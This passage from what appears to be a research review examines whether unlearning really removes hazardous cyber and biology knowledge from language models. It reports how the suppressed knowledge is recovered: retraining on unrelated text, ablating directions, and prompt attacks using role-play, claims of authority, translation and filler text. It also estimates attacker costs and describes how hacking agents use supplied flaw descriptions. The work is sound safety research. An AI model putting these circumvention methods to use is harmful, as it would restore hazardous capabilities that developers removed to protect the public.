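| Training on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Training on ten examples restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed and lowered the score on a general exam by less than two points. Training on a thousand such examples restored the full score for all three models. RMU was much easier to undo than refusal training.

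The examples came from the retain set, which by construction excludes the hazardous material, so the model should not have been able to learn the answers from them. Deeb and Roger's notation makes this argument exact. With $U(\theta)$ again for the unlearned weights and $Y$ for the answer, let $D$ be the unrelated text and $f$ the retraining. If $D$ has no connection with either the answer or the weights, then

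$$I\big(f(U(\theta), D);\,Y\big) \le I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big).$$

Retraining on such text can't increase what the weights reveal about the answer. If unlearning had erased the fact, the right-hand side would be zero, and the retrained model could only guess. Since it did far better than guess, the right-hand side was above zero all along. (Training on the forget set itself also restores the score, but then the inequality no longer applies, because the model may simply be learning the material again.)

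A model can hardly learn enough from ten passages to raise its score on 1,273 biology questions by more than 30 points. The passages may not be entirely unrelated to the questions, since the retain set for biology holds general biology, and a little of that could in principle help a model reason its way to a few answers. Łucki and colleagues also recovered the whole score without training, by removing a direction at each layer, and they developed a version of that technique that doesn't need the original model for comparison.

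Recovering a fact from unrelated text proves that it was still in the model, but a failed recovery may only mean that the researchers tried the wrong method. In the second row of the table, for example, someone who had stopped after reading the middle layers would have found RMU close to chance throughout the model and might well have concluded that the knowledge was erased.

The blocks usually don't resemble a trained refusal either. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a refusal mechanism in biology checkpoints made with six unlearning methods. Only one had a clean direction that controlled refusal, and removing it cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%. Whatever blocked answers in the others worked differently, so a developer can't rule out hidden knowledge just because a model doesn't refuse.

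Erasure seems possible if a developer plans for it before training. Anthropic tested a method called GRAM, which steers what a model learns about each sensitive subject into its own module during training. Deleting the module removed the ability and resisted its recovery about as well as never training on that material. An unlearning technique applied to a finished model only suppressed the knowledge, which came back after a small amount of further training. The tests used models of up to 5 billion parameters, and one of the "sensitive" subjects was a niche programming language that stood in for specialised dual-use code.

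### Whether a prompt is enough

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from methods that need access to the model's weights. Users of hosted models don't have that access, so they would have to bypass the block with a well-chosen prompt.

The most alarming figure comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), work that Microsoft Research publicised in November 2026. It is about unlearning biographies, not hacking knowledge. The researchers taught a small Llama model the biographies of 200 invented authors, from a standard test set for unlearning, then applied four unlearning methods to make it forget two of them. Because these people are invented, the model can't have learned the facts anywhere else.

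The methods did well on the usual statistical measure of forgetting. Three scored above 0.91 out of 1, and RMU scored 0.765. A second model then wrote prompts to extract the facts, and rewrote those that failed. The prompts included role-play, claims of authority and half-finished passages for the unlearned model to complete. A third model judged how much of the true answer came out. The attacks' success rate ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model before any unlearning.

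Those percentages probably overstate what came back. An attack counted as a success if the judge scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a person checked ten of the judge's decisions, three were wrong, and in two of those the model had made up a plausible but false answer. In the paper's main example, the model gives the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. It would be more useful to compare these results with those of a model that had never seen the two authors, since the same judge might credit that model with some successes too.

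Even with a generous discount, much of the material evidently survived. It is unclear how far this applies to hacking, because the model learned these biographies in one short round of training, whereas facts about common hacking tools appear in many documents over a long pretraining. Multiple-choice prompts succeeded least often, in 45% to 70% of tests, so a quiz may be a poor test of what a model will reveal in conversation.

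Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, got a much more reassuring result for some methods. They tested eight unlearning techniques on three families of models, mainly with the biology quiz, and attacked the models without access to the weights. They turned questions into conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms and added irrelevant text in front.

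RMU and TAR withstood all of this, but a method called ELM, which trains the model to avoid words that would mark it as an expert, did not. Filler in another language was enough to raise the ELM model's score from around 30% to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the format of models' answers was hiding knowledge. A model might give B the highest probability and yet write a refusal, rambling text or gibberish. They compared what each model wrote with the probabilities it gave to the four letters. The two agreed closely, which suggests that the written answers were not hiding a letter the model rated as more likely. RMU was a partial exception. Only 40% of its answers were a single letter, and about 40% of those were right. The testers credited the remaining answers with 25%, the rate for guessing, so part of RMU's overall score of about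 30% comes from that credit.

Some researchers conclude that the unlearning method RMU removes knowledge fairly robustly, but Łucki and colleagues recovered nearly all of the knowledge from models treated with it. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in method.

Rewording a question doesn't change its subject, so if RMU responds to hazardous biology in general, a poem about a pathogen sets off the disturbance as surely as a plain question does. Resistance to rewording therefore shows that the block is reliable, but not whether the model still holds the facts. The check on answer format has a similar limit, because both of the measures that Jang and colleagues compared depend on answer letters. When Shone and Dunlap dropped the letters, most of their checkpoints began to favour the right answers again.

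Jang and colleagues also looked inside the models by training small classifiers to pick out the right answer from the activations. After RMU they found nothing useful, which agrees with the near-chance figure that Łucki and colleagues got from the middle layers, though the two groups drew different conclusions. Both methods measure activations, which are what the model computes on a given question, but the facts are stored in the weights. If a disturbance early in the model spoils the calculation, the answer never appears in the activations, even though every weight needed to produce it may be intact. Removing the disturbance makes the answer appear again.

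TAR's case is different because Jang and colleagues suspected that its resistance came partly from a general loss of ability. Its score on a short general exam had fallen. This would fit the mechanism 新智元 describes, in which unlearning greatly amplifies neurons that are active on all text, but the two studies may not have used the same checkpoints.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) offers the closest comparison for cybersecurity. The researchers attacked five kinds of unlearned model with three techniques. One uses the model's weights to tune a prompt, and the other two work without access to the weights. The researchers wrote 100 safe but expert-level security questions with the help of GPT-5.2 and had a human expert check them. Here are the percentages of correct answers for Zephyr-7B.

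| Version | WMDP-Cyber, plain questions | WMDP-Cyber, best attack | Safe security questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | – | 96 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 31.8 | 46 |
| ELM | 29.3 | 34.9 | 35 |
| NPO | 32.5 | 36.8 | 56 |
| SimNPO | 34.0 | 33.5 | 62 |
| OrthoGrad | 25.0 | 34.5 | 30 |

OrthoGrad, which is designed to keep its forgetting updates from interfering with retained knowledge, has the best score when no attack is made. Attacks reverse more than half of the loss it causes, compared with about an eighth for RMU. Attacks with only outside access mostly achieved little, and Diamant and colleagues conclude that the models are "relatively safe without full access".

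The last column shows the loss of ability that came with that safety. RMU halved the model's score on harmless security questions, and it did far more damage to Llama-3-8B. No attack recovered anything from Llama-3-8B after RMU, but the model's score had also dropped from 60% to 23% on a general exam and to 25% on the harmless security questions. This is hardly a success for unlearning, because the model resisted attack by becoming unable to answer most questions.

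Łucki and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues got different results on the biology quiz, though they used the same public RMU checkpoint and the same kind of machine-optimised prompt. The first group reached 53.9% and the second 36.4%. These attacks depend heavily on careful tuning, so a low figure may reflect the attacker's effort as much as the model. Gupta and colleagues found that RMU leaked the most of their four methods. It had also been the least effective at forgetting, and a biography of an invented author looks much like any other biography, which may give a topic-based disturbance little to respond to.

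In hosted models, RMU's block on cyber knowledge looks fairly resistant to ordinary prompting, at least in small models from 2023 and 2024, though Deeb and Roger's warning about hand-crafted jailbreaks still applies. There is strong evidence that the facts are only hidden and that someone with the weights can recover them, and this evidence now covers many more methods than RMU.

### From quiz answers to attacks

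In all these recoveries, the model only answers factual questions. Ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is easier than producing that answer unaided, and much easier than using it to break into a system.

A model that regains its quiz score may also be less capable than the score suggests. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations in chosen directions, and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage this does to written answers. An agent attacks by writing commands and code, so the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues restored to 64.7% by removing directions could be noticeably worse than the original model at writing a working script, even though it scores slightly higher on the quiz.

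Conversely, a block that stays in place could hamper an agent more than the loss of some facts would. An agent carrying out an attack reads source code, error messages and scan results for hours. If these trigger the disturbance, it would corrupt the agent's processing at nearly every step, including steps that need no special knowledge. But they might barely trigger it, because scan results may not look much like the GitHub passages in the forget set.

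## How much retraining restores the ability

An attacker who has a model's weights can retrain it, whether unlearning hid the cyber knowledge or erased it. The protection then depends entirely on how much work it takes to restore the model's hacking ability.

How much retraining is needed matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can neither prevent the retraining nor see it. One skilled person can also retrain the model and publish it for everyone to use. A company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted models has more control, because it runs the training itself and can test the result. But its customers may undo the unlearning by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can be enough. How much retraining is needed matters little for people who can only send prompts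 through a guarded interface, because they can't retrain the model.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

When retraining on hacking text raises an unlearned model's quiz score, the model may have recovered hidden knowledge or learned the answers again. Deeb and Roger designed their 2024 experiment to distinguish between these two possibilities.

Researchers collected facts that give no clue to one another. For example, knowing the year of one twentieth-century event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another. They divided the facts into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four groups, 628 facts in total, and tested it on the fifth. Since the model couldn't have learned the test answers from the retraining, they must still have been in the weights if its score rose a long way.

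They checked the design with random birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen these birth years was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing.

Facts from pretraining behaved very differently. Deeb and Roger measured recovery as a ratio of accuracies on the held-out group $V$:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

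Both models get the same retraining, so gains from practicing the quiz format don't count as recovery. $R$ was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, when the unlearning left the model's other knowledge largely intact.

Lucky guesses inflate this ratio somewhat. If the original model scores 60%, a model that had lost every fact would still score 25% by guessing, which gives $R = 42\%$. At $R = 88\%$, the unlearned model scores about 53%, so it has still regained roughly four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

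The result was different for facts the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning. RMU still hid these facts without removing them, but $R$ fell below 35% for the other two methods. Testing a method on invented facts that a model has just been taught may therefore make it look more thorough than it would be on real hacking knowledge.

The design works only for separate facts, so it can't measure a skill such as exploit development, where practice on some problems helps with others. The 88% therefore doesn't show how much retraining it would take to restore an agent's ability to carry out attacks.

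### Methods built to resist relearning

An unlearning method can resist retraining by ruining the model's general ability. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), three methods kept Zephyr-7B at about 25% on WMDP-Cyber even after retraining, but those models also scored about 25% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. RMU preserved the model's general ability, but retraining raised its WMDP-Cyber score from 27.0% to 42.4%, almost the original level. A useful method has to keep the WMDP-Cyber score low after retraining while keeping the MMLU score high.

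Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that retraining can undo earlier unlearning methods because those methods also damage general concepts. For example, training a model to be less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" can weaken the link between France and Paris, but it can also damage the model's grasp of the word "capital". In a small Llama model, unlearning the fact about Paris weakened the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much. An attacker's training text contains many of the same general concepts, so retraining on it repairs them, and the model can recall the unlearned fact again.

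Before each update, CIR finds the patterns that recur across the forget set and removes them from the calculation, which makes the update more specific to the individual fact. Sondej and Yang stopped the unlearning as soon as the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%. They compared CIR with Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that disrupts activations on harmful text, on WMDP-Cyber questions using Deeb and Roger's design. The drop in accuracy that remained after retraining was 30 times as large with CIR, even though they had allowed Circuit Breakers to do 30 times as much general damage. The ratio is so large partly because Circuit Breakers had almost no effect left after retraining.

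Xiao and colleagues added a second idea, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly moves them along the dominant directions. Related text uses those directions too, so retraining soon moves the activations back. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along direction $k$ that retraining reverses is

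$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover by the same share. MCU therefore aims the unlearning at the minor directions.

The table gives Sondej and Yang's results for Llama-3.1-8B on a filtered set of WMDP-Cyber questions, again with retraining on other facts. MLP Breaking is their own starting method, which disrupts the parts of each layer that hold most factual knowledge. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows the retrained model's lead over guessing as a share of the original model's lead.

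| Method | MMLU after unlearning | Cyber score after unlearning | Cyber score after retraining | Share of original lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 91% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 78% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 56% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 37% |
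| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 20% |

Retraining restores nine-tenths of the lead after RMU alone, but only a fifth after the best combination, which barely lowers the model's MMLU score. Ranking these methods by their scores straight after unlearning would have been misleading, because RMU with CIR looks about as good as the best combination before retraining.

Some of the remaining recovery may only be better guessing. In Sondej and Yang's comparison, the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cyber questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the seven other questions. The sample is tiny, but a model could plausibly learn from the quiz format that long answers are often right.

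These experiments also let the attacker train only on facts that aren't in the test. A real attacker with suitable hacking text could train on all of it. Good resistance in the table means little hidden knowledge is left to recover, but it doesn't measure how long it would take to teach the model that knowledge again.

Two other methods from 2026 seem mainly to slow the attacker down. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) confine unlearning to the small share of weights that matter most for hazardous answers. Their method lowered Qwen3-8B's WMDP-Cyber score from 61.7% to 39.9%, so the model kept two-fifths of its lead over random guessing even before retraining. In their relearning tests, the score recovered more slowly than with rival methods, but Das and Roy describe recovery as "delayed rather than prevented". *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports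 a similar benefit on the biology quiz. After retraining on 60 samples, a model protected by its method scored 36%, compared with 63% for one treated with NPO alone.

Such results depend on how hard the tester tries. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained protected models at five learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). They counted the steps until accuracy on the biology quiz passed 60%. At the lowest rate, the TAR model had reached only 31% after 510 steps, so testing that rate alone would have made TAR look successful. At the highest rate, the TAR model passed 60% after about 66 steps and the RMU model after about 23. None of the unlearning methods they tested resisted retraining at all five rates, though they did not test CIR or MCU.

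Rosati and colleagues also built a defence that makes ordinary retraining break the model. They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by accepting a larger model. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, but not methods that remove information.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data removal by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The researchers built a filter from a list of terms in hazardous biology papers. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged text to a separate model, which decided what to keep. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss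 of ability outside biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected after training by methods such as Circuit Breakers. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not restore the filtered models' biology knowledge. Filtering therefore has an advantage for a company whose customers fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

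All of this concerned biology. O'Brien and colleagues did not remove any hacking material, and they measured knowledge with quiz questions, not practical tasks.

The size of the advantage is also less certain than the 10,000-step result suggests. When Rosati and colleagues retrained one of the filtered models, it passed 60% on the biology quiz after about 126 steps at their highest learning rate. At a lower rate, it scored 48% after 510 steps. Data removal lasted longest among the safeguards that ordinary retraining could undo, but at the highest rate it lasted only about two to six times as long as the unlearning methods. The results may differ partly because the studies used different questions. O'Brien and colleagues discarded those that other models could answer from the options alone, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology quiz. Rosati and colleagues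 also compared safeguards across different base models, which may learn at different speeds.

*DETER* (2026), which proposes another way to suppress knowledge during pretraining, uses a better test. It adjusts the attacker's learning rate and measures how much retraining a model needs to match one trained on all the data. Some evidence suggests that data removal does not become less effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found it reduced the targeted ability more in larger models, though their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

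The biology result may carry over to only part of hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data removal works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking ability fits neither description well. The options of an obscure attack tool are precise and rare, but much of an attacker's skill overlaps with ordinary debugging, so data removal should work better on the tool options than on the skill.

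O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, which they think could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This text is easier to get for hacking, because a computer can often check whether an attack worked. A model can attempt practice tasks and then be trained on its successful attempts, so no expert has to write the examples.

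### From the quiz to capture-the-flag tasks

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget, without help from experts or a stronger model. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model. They tested it on 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag tasks from a high-school competition.

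The agent solved 58% of the tasks on a single attempt. With eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36, the researchers raised the success rate by more than 40% of its starting value, to above 81%. Part of this gain comes from allowing several attempts at each task, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. A real attacker can often retry against a private copy of a program, but not against a login page that locks the account after a few failures.

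Researchers trained the model on 33 successful attempts at other InterCode tasks, and it then did consistently better on the test tasks. Too much of this training made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying again. The agent gained most for the money when the model instead rewrote its own task instructions after each failure.

Wei and colleagues spent $36 training a model to make better use of an ability it already had. They hadn't removed anything from the model, so the figure doesn't show what it would cost to restore a removed ability. A model that really lacked cyber knowledge might solve too few practice tasks to have much to train on. But if unlearning had only hidden the knowledge, the same training might make it usable again, much as training on unrelated text restores scores on the quiz.

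To find out, a researcher would have to give the same budget $B$ to an intact model and to one with its cyber knowledge removed, and compare their success rates $S$ on the same tasks:

$$\Delta(B) = S_{\text{intact}}(B) - S_{\text{removed}}(B)$$

Removal protects against an attacker with budget $B$ only to the extent that $\Delta(B)$ stays large. Wei and colleagues measured the first term for only one model and one small budget, but their result shows that testing a model as released can understate what an attacker would get from it.

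Larger training efforts have had more modest results on harder tasks. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at capture-the-flag tasks, but the model still did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models at the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the trained model also stayed below the level of cyber risk that the company classes as High, even though OpenAI used its own advanced training tools.

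*Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes training a newer open Qwen model on examples of exploit development. The model's score for demonstrated exploit abilities rose from 12.96% to 19.05%. In related models, extra coding training sometimes improved capture-the-flag results and sometimes made them much worse, depending on whether the examples taught the right kind of security reasoning, so an attacker can't count on general coding practice to restore a missing skill. But neither this experiment nor OpenAI's started with a model whose cyber knowledge had been deliberately removed.

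### What the attacker would pay

The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but their costs are all small.

| Source | Starting model and test | Retraining or other effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Unlearned, quiz facts | 628 facts | At least 88% of accuracy back |
| Sondej and Yang | Unlearned with CIR, cyber quiz | At most two hours on one A100 chip, including the unlearning | Partial recovery |
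| Rosati and colleagues | Unlearned, biology quiz | About 20 to 66 steps at the highest learning rate | Accuracy above 60% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Data removal, biology quiz | About 17 hours on two H200 chips | Substantial resistance |
| Wei and colleagues | Nothing removed, capture-the-flag tasks | Eight hours on one H100, under $36 | From 58% to above 81% |

Wei and colleagues' estimate implies a price of up to $4.50 an hour for one chip. At that price, the attack that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted would cost about $150. The H200 is a newer chip and may cost more to rent, but even several times $150 would not deter a criminal group. These figures leave out the attacker's time, skill and training data, which probably cost more than renting the chips.

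An attacker can avoid retraining by switching to another capable open model. If that model is about as good at hacking as the weakened one was before the removal, nobody has a reason to restore the weakened one, however little retraining that would take, and the removal has prevented very little. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made a similar comparison for biology and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests.

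Restoring a model's cyber knowledge is worthwhile only if the model, with that knowledge intact, would be clearly better at attacks than anything else an attacker can download. The developer of a leading open model, such as Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro, therefore needs a removal method that withstands people who have good reason to spend far more than $150 on undoing it.

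## Whether tools, web search and supplied documents replace the removed facts

An attacker may not need to retrain a model or switch to another one, because an agent can look up facts that the model lacks. Removing those facts still gives some protection if the agent can't find them or can't use what it finds, but if it finds them easily, the removal adds little more than a few extra commands to the attacker's work.

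### What an agent can find while it works

Attack tools come with manuals, and many list their options on request. A scanner reports which services a target runs, often with version numbers, and the agent can then search public databases for known flaws in those versions. If the program is open source, the agent can read the code. When an attempt fails, the error message often gives a clue to the reason.

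Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *CyberGym*, a large test of whether agents can reproduce known flaws. An agent running on GPT-4.1 had to crash an image-processing program, given its source code and a short description of the flaw. The agent searched the code for words from the description, found a sample image in the right format and installed a program it needed to inspect the image. Its first altered image had no effect, but the second caused the crash. The agent got all the details specific to the image-processing program from the description and the files.

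Other clues help only an agent that already knows a good deal. The security companies Wiz Research and Irregular tested agents running 2025 models on ten websites modelled on real break-ins. Their report, *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, describes one agent that recognised the software behind a bank's website from the layout of a generic error page, then immediately tried to exploit a common mistake in how people set that software up. An agent without this knowledge might not have realised that there was anything to look up.

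The agents solved nine of the ten challenges. To solve the tenth, they had to search public code repositories for leaked passwords, but they kept attacking the website directly. In a real investigation, the companies gave an agent three directories that an earlier scan had found. It spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on them without success. A human investigator searched more widely and took about five minutes to find the way in. The agent could have run the same wider search, so it failed through poor judgement about where to look.

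*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analyses 28 systems for penetration testing (breaking into a computer system with its owner's permission) and makes a similar distinction. Better tools and retrieved knowledge fix some failures, but others persist regardless of the tools because the agents can't tell how hard a task is while working on it, and so plan badly.

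Text about hacking can teach both facts and judgement. An account of an old break-in may name a tool and also show why the attacker moved from one machine to another. An agent can easily look up the tool's options, but it is much harder to learn from a search how to decide where to go next. Tools such as web search should therefore make up for lost facts better than for any lost judgement.

### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

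Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using knowledge that somebody puts back in its prompt. Language models can often do an unfamiliar task from a description alone, an ability called in-context learning. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ a set of questions about the removed subject. With the right context,

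$$\hat{M}(\text{context} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X}),$$

so the unlearned model answers roughly as the original did.

One paper gives the example of a model that has forgotten tigers. The model still knows what a cat is, and it knows "big" and "striped" because it needs them to describe zebras. A user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat and then ask about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove those concepts too, which would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Cybersecurity has the same problem because an exploit relies on ordinary facts about memory, files and networks that any good programming model needs.

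The argument applies equally to removing data before training. Unlearning can at best produce a model like one that never read about tigers, and a user can explain tigers to that model too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. They ran no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without hazardous biology text could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

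Supplied information can replace the removed facts only if it contains the right knowledge and the model can reason with it. A novice may be unable to explain the missing idea to the model, but a web search may find an explanation.

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools can replace removed facts. They used small Qwen models that had unlearned facts about the Harry Potter books or about famous people, and scored how much of the correct answer each model gave with and without tools such as web search.

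| Facts and model | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |

Tools also help the original models, so the fair comparison is between the two versions with the same tools. In that comparison, tools closed between half and three-quarters of the gap caused by unlearning. The unlearned models generally used tools more often when asked about the removed subjects.

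Chen and colleagues then trained the models not to seek the removed facts. With tools, the score on famous people fell from 68.6 to 47.5, still slightly above the unlearned model's score without tools. An attacker with the weights could probably retrain the models to seek these facts.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, seem to have found the opposite. When they gave unlearned 8-billion-parameter models a search tool, the average score fell from 29.7 to 12.9 on forgotten facts and from 34.9 to 17.3 on facts the models were meant to keep.

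This is weak evidence against Shumailov and colleagues, because Lin and colleagues' search collection held no record of the forgotten people. They also didn't test the original models with search, so it is unclear whether unlearning caused the decline or the models were bad at using the tool. They suggest that the altered weights may conflict with the text the search returns. If so, unlearning could make it harder for an agent to use what it looks up.

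These experiments cover simple facts that one search can return. They are a reasonable guide to whether an agent can recover the name of an attack tool, but a poor guide to whether it can recover the skill of finding a new flaw.

### Unlearning during a conversation

An attacker might also recover hidden knowledge just by continuing to talk to the model. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this on WMDP-Cyber with versions of Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They used the unlearning methods gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and also ran the first two with extra training to protect general knowledge.

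In one test, when a model answered a question incorrectly, they told it so and made it choose from the other three options. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The gradient ascent and NPO models chose correctly 40% to 53% of the time, so some knowledge had evidently survived. The RMU models stayed close to guessing, at 33% to 35%.

In another test, Pan and Wang asked the model five questions, giving it the correct answer after each mistake, and then asked it a WMDP-Cyber question. No unlearned model gained as much as five percentage points, whether the earlier questions were about cybersecurity or sociology. When they instead put five worked examples with correct answers in the prompt, the largest gain was about seven points.

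These small gains don't contradict Shumailov and colleagues, because the conversation never contained the answer to the question being tested. The test measures whether talking about a subject revives hidden facts, not whether a model can use a fact supplied to it. Several of the models were also badly damaged. Those treated with gradient ascent or NPO scored only 23% to 33% on MMLU before any conversation, compared with 55% to 57% for the original models, so they might have failed even with the right information in the prompt.

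RMU left general knowledge almost intact until cybersecurity came up in the conversation. The table gives the RMU models' MMLU scores after different conversations, all in multiple-choice form.

| Model | No conversation | After five sociology questions | After five cyber questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with RMU | 55.2% | 60.9% | 23.0% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 54.3% | 55.4% | 22.9% |

Five cyber questions were enough to push both models below 25%, the score expected from guessing, on an exam that is mostly unrelated to hacking. The Llama model scored exactly the same when the cyber questions were open-ended, which suggests that it had started answering every exam question with the same letter.

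### Tests that give agents more or less information

Some hands-on tests vary how much information an agent has about its target. They show how much an attack can depend on a piece of information, but they don't measure unlearning because they use intact models.

The best-known early result comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). One-day vulnerabilities are flaws that are publicly known but that some users haven't yet fixed. The researchers gave a GPT-4 agent a web browser, a search tool and a command line, and tested it on 15 of these flaws. With the public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 87% of them in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one flaw (7%).

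Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those when given their descriptions. The model presumably had no memory of these flaws, so the short descriptions in the prompt supplied the information it lacked. Without descriptions, the agent still identified the right flaw in a third of cases, but it exploited only one of the flaws it identified. The descriptions therefore seem to have helped the agent carry out attacks as well as find flaws.

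Fang and colleagues gave the same descriptions to nine weaker models, but none exploited any of the flaws because they lacked the skill to use the information. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that agents in earlier work on hacking websites similarly depended on supplied information, doing far worse without documents or detailed instructions.

Later tests are larger. CyberGym has 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects and gives the agent one of four amounts of information:

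- Level 0 provides only the source code.
- Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed when someone triggered the flaw.
- Level 3 adds the repair and the repaired code.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes level 1 as the most realistic, because levels 2 and 3 reveal part of the solution. The GPT-4.1 agent reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, about 9% at level 1, and a much larger share at levels 2 and 3.

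Wang and colleagues also checked whether agents did better on flaws that might have appeared in the model's training data. For four models, they compared results on flaws disclosed before and after the training data ended and found no statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. When an agent has the code and a description, prior knowledge of that specific flaw seems to add little. The newer groups were small, at 88 to 142 flaws, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. The models also had general knowledge of how such flaws work, which unlearning would try to remove.

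*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. Agents got the public description of the flaw in the one-day setting but had to find the flaw themselves in the zero-day setting. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best original success rates as 12.5% with the description and 10% without it, a difference of one flaw. It also mentions a later audit that corrected the grading.

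Tools made a larger difference than descriptions. In the one-day setting, an agent designed for capture-the-flag tasks solved 2.5% of the tasks in up to five attempts, while a team of agents with suitable attack tools solved 13%. The team was also designed differently, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran similar comparisons on newer models in *AgentCyberRange*. One part of their test has 110 flaws in 15 web applications, and the other has eight simulated networks containing 156 machines. For the web applications, the fullest hints tell the agent which pages are vulnerable and what type of flaw each one has. For the networks, the fullest hints include a map, known flaws and details such as where to find leaked passwords.

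| Test and agent | Added information | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4, five attempts | Public description | 7% | 87% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Description | 3.5% | About 9% |
| Zhu and colleagues, best agent, five attempts | Public description | 10% | 12.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5, web applications | Vulnerable pages and flaw types | 16.1% | 33.0% |
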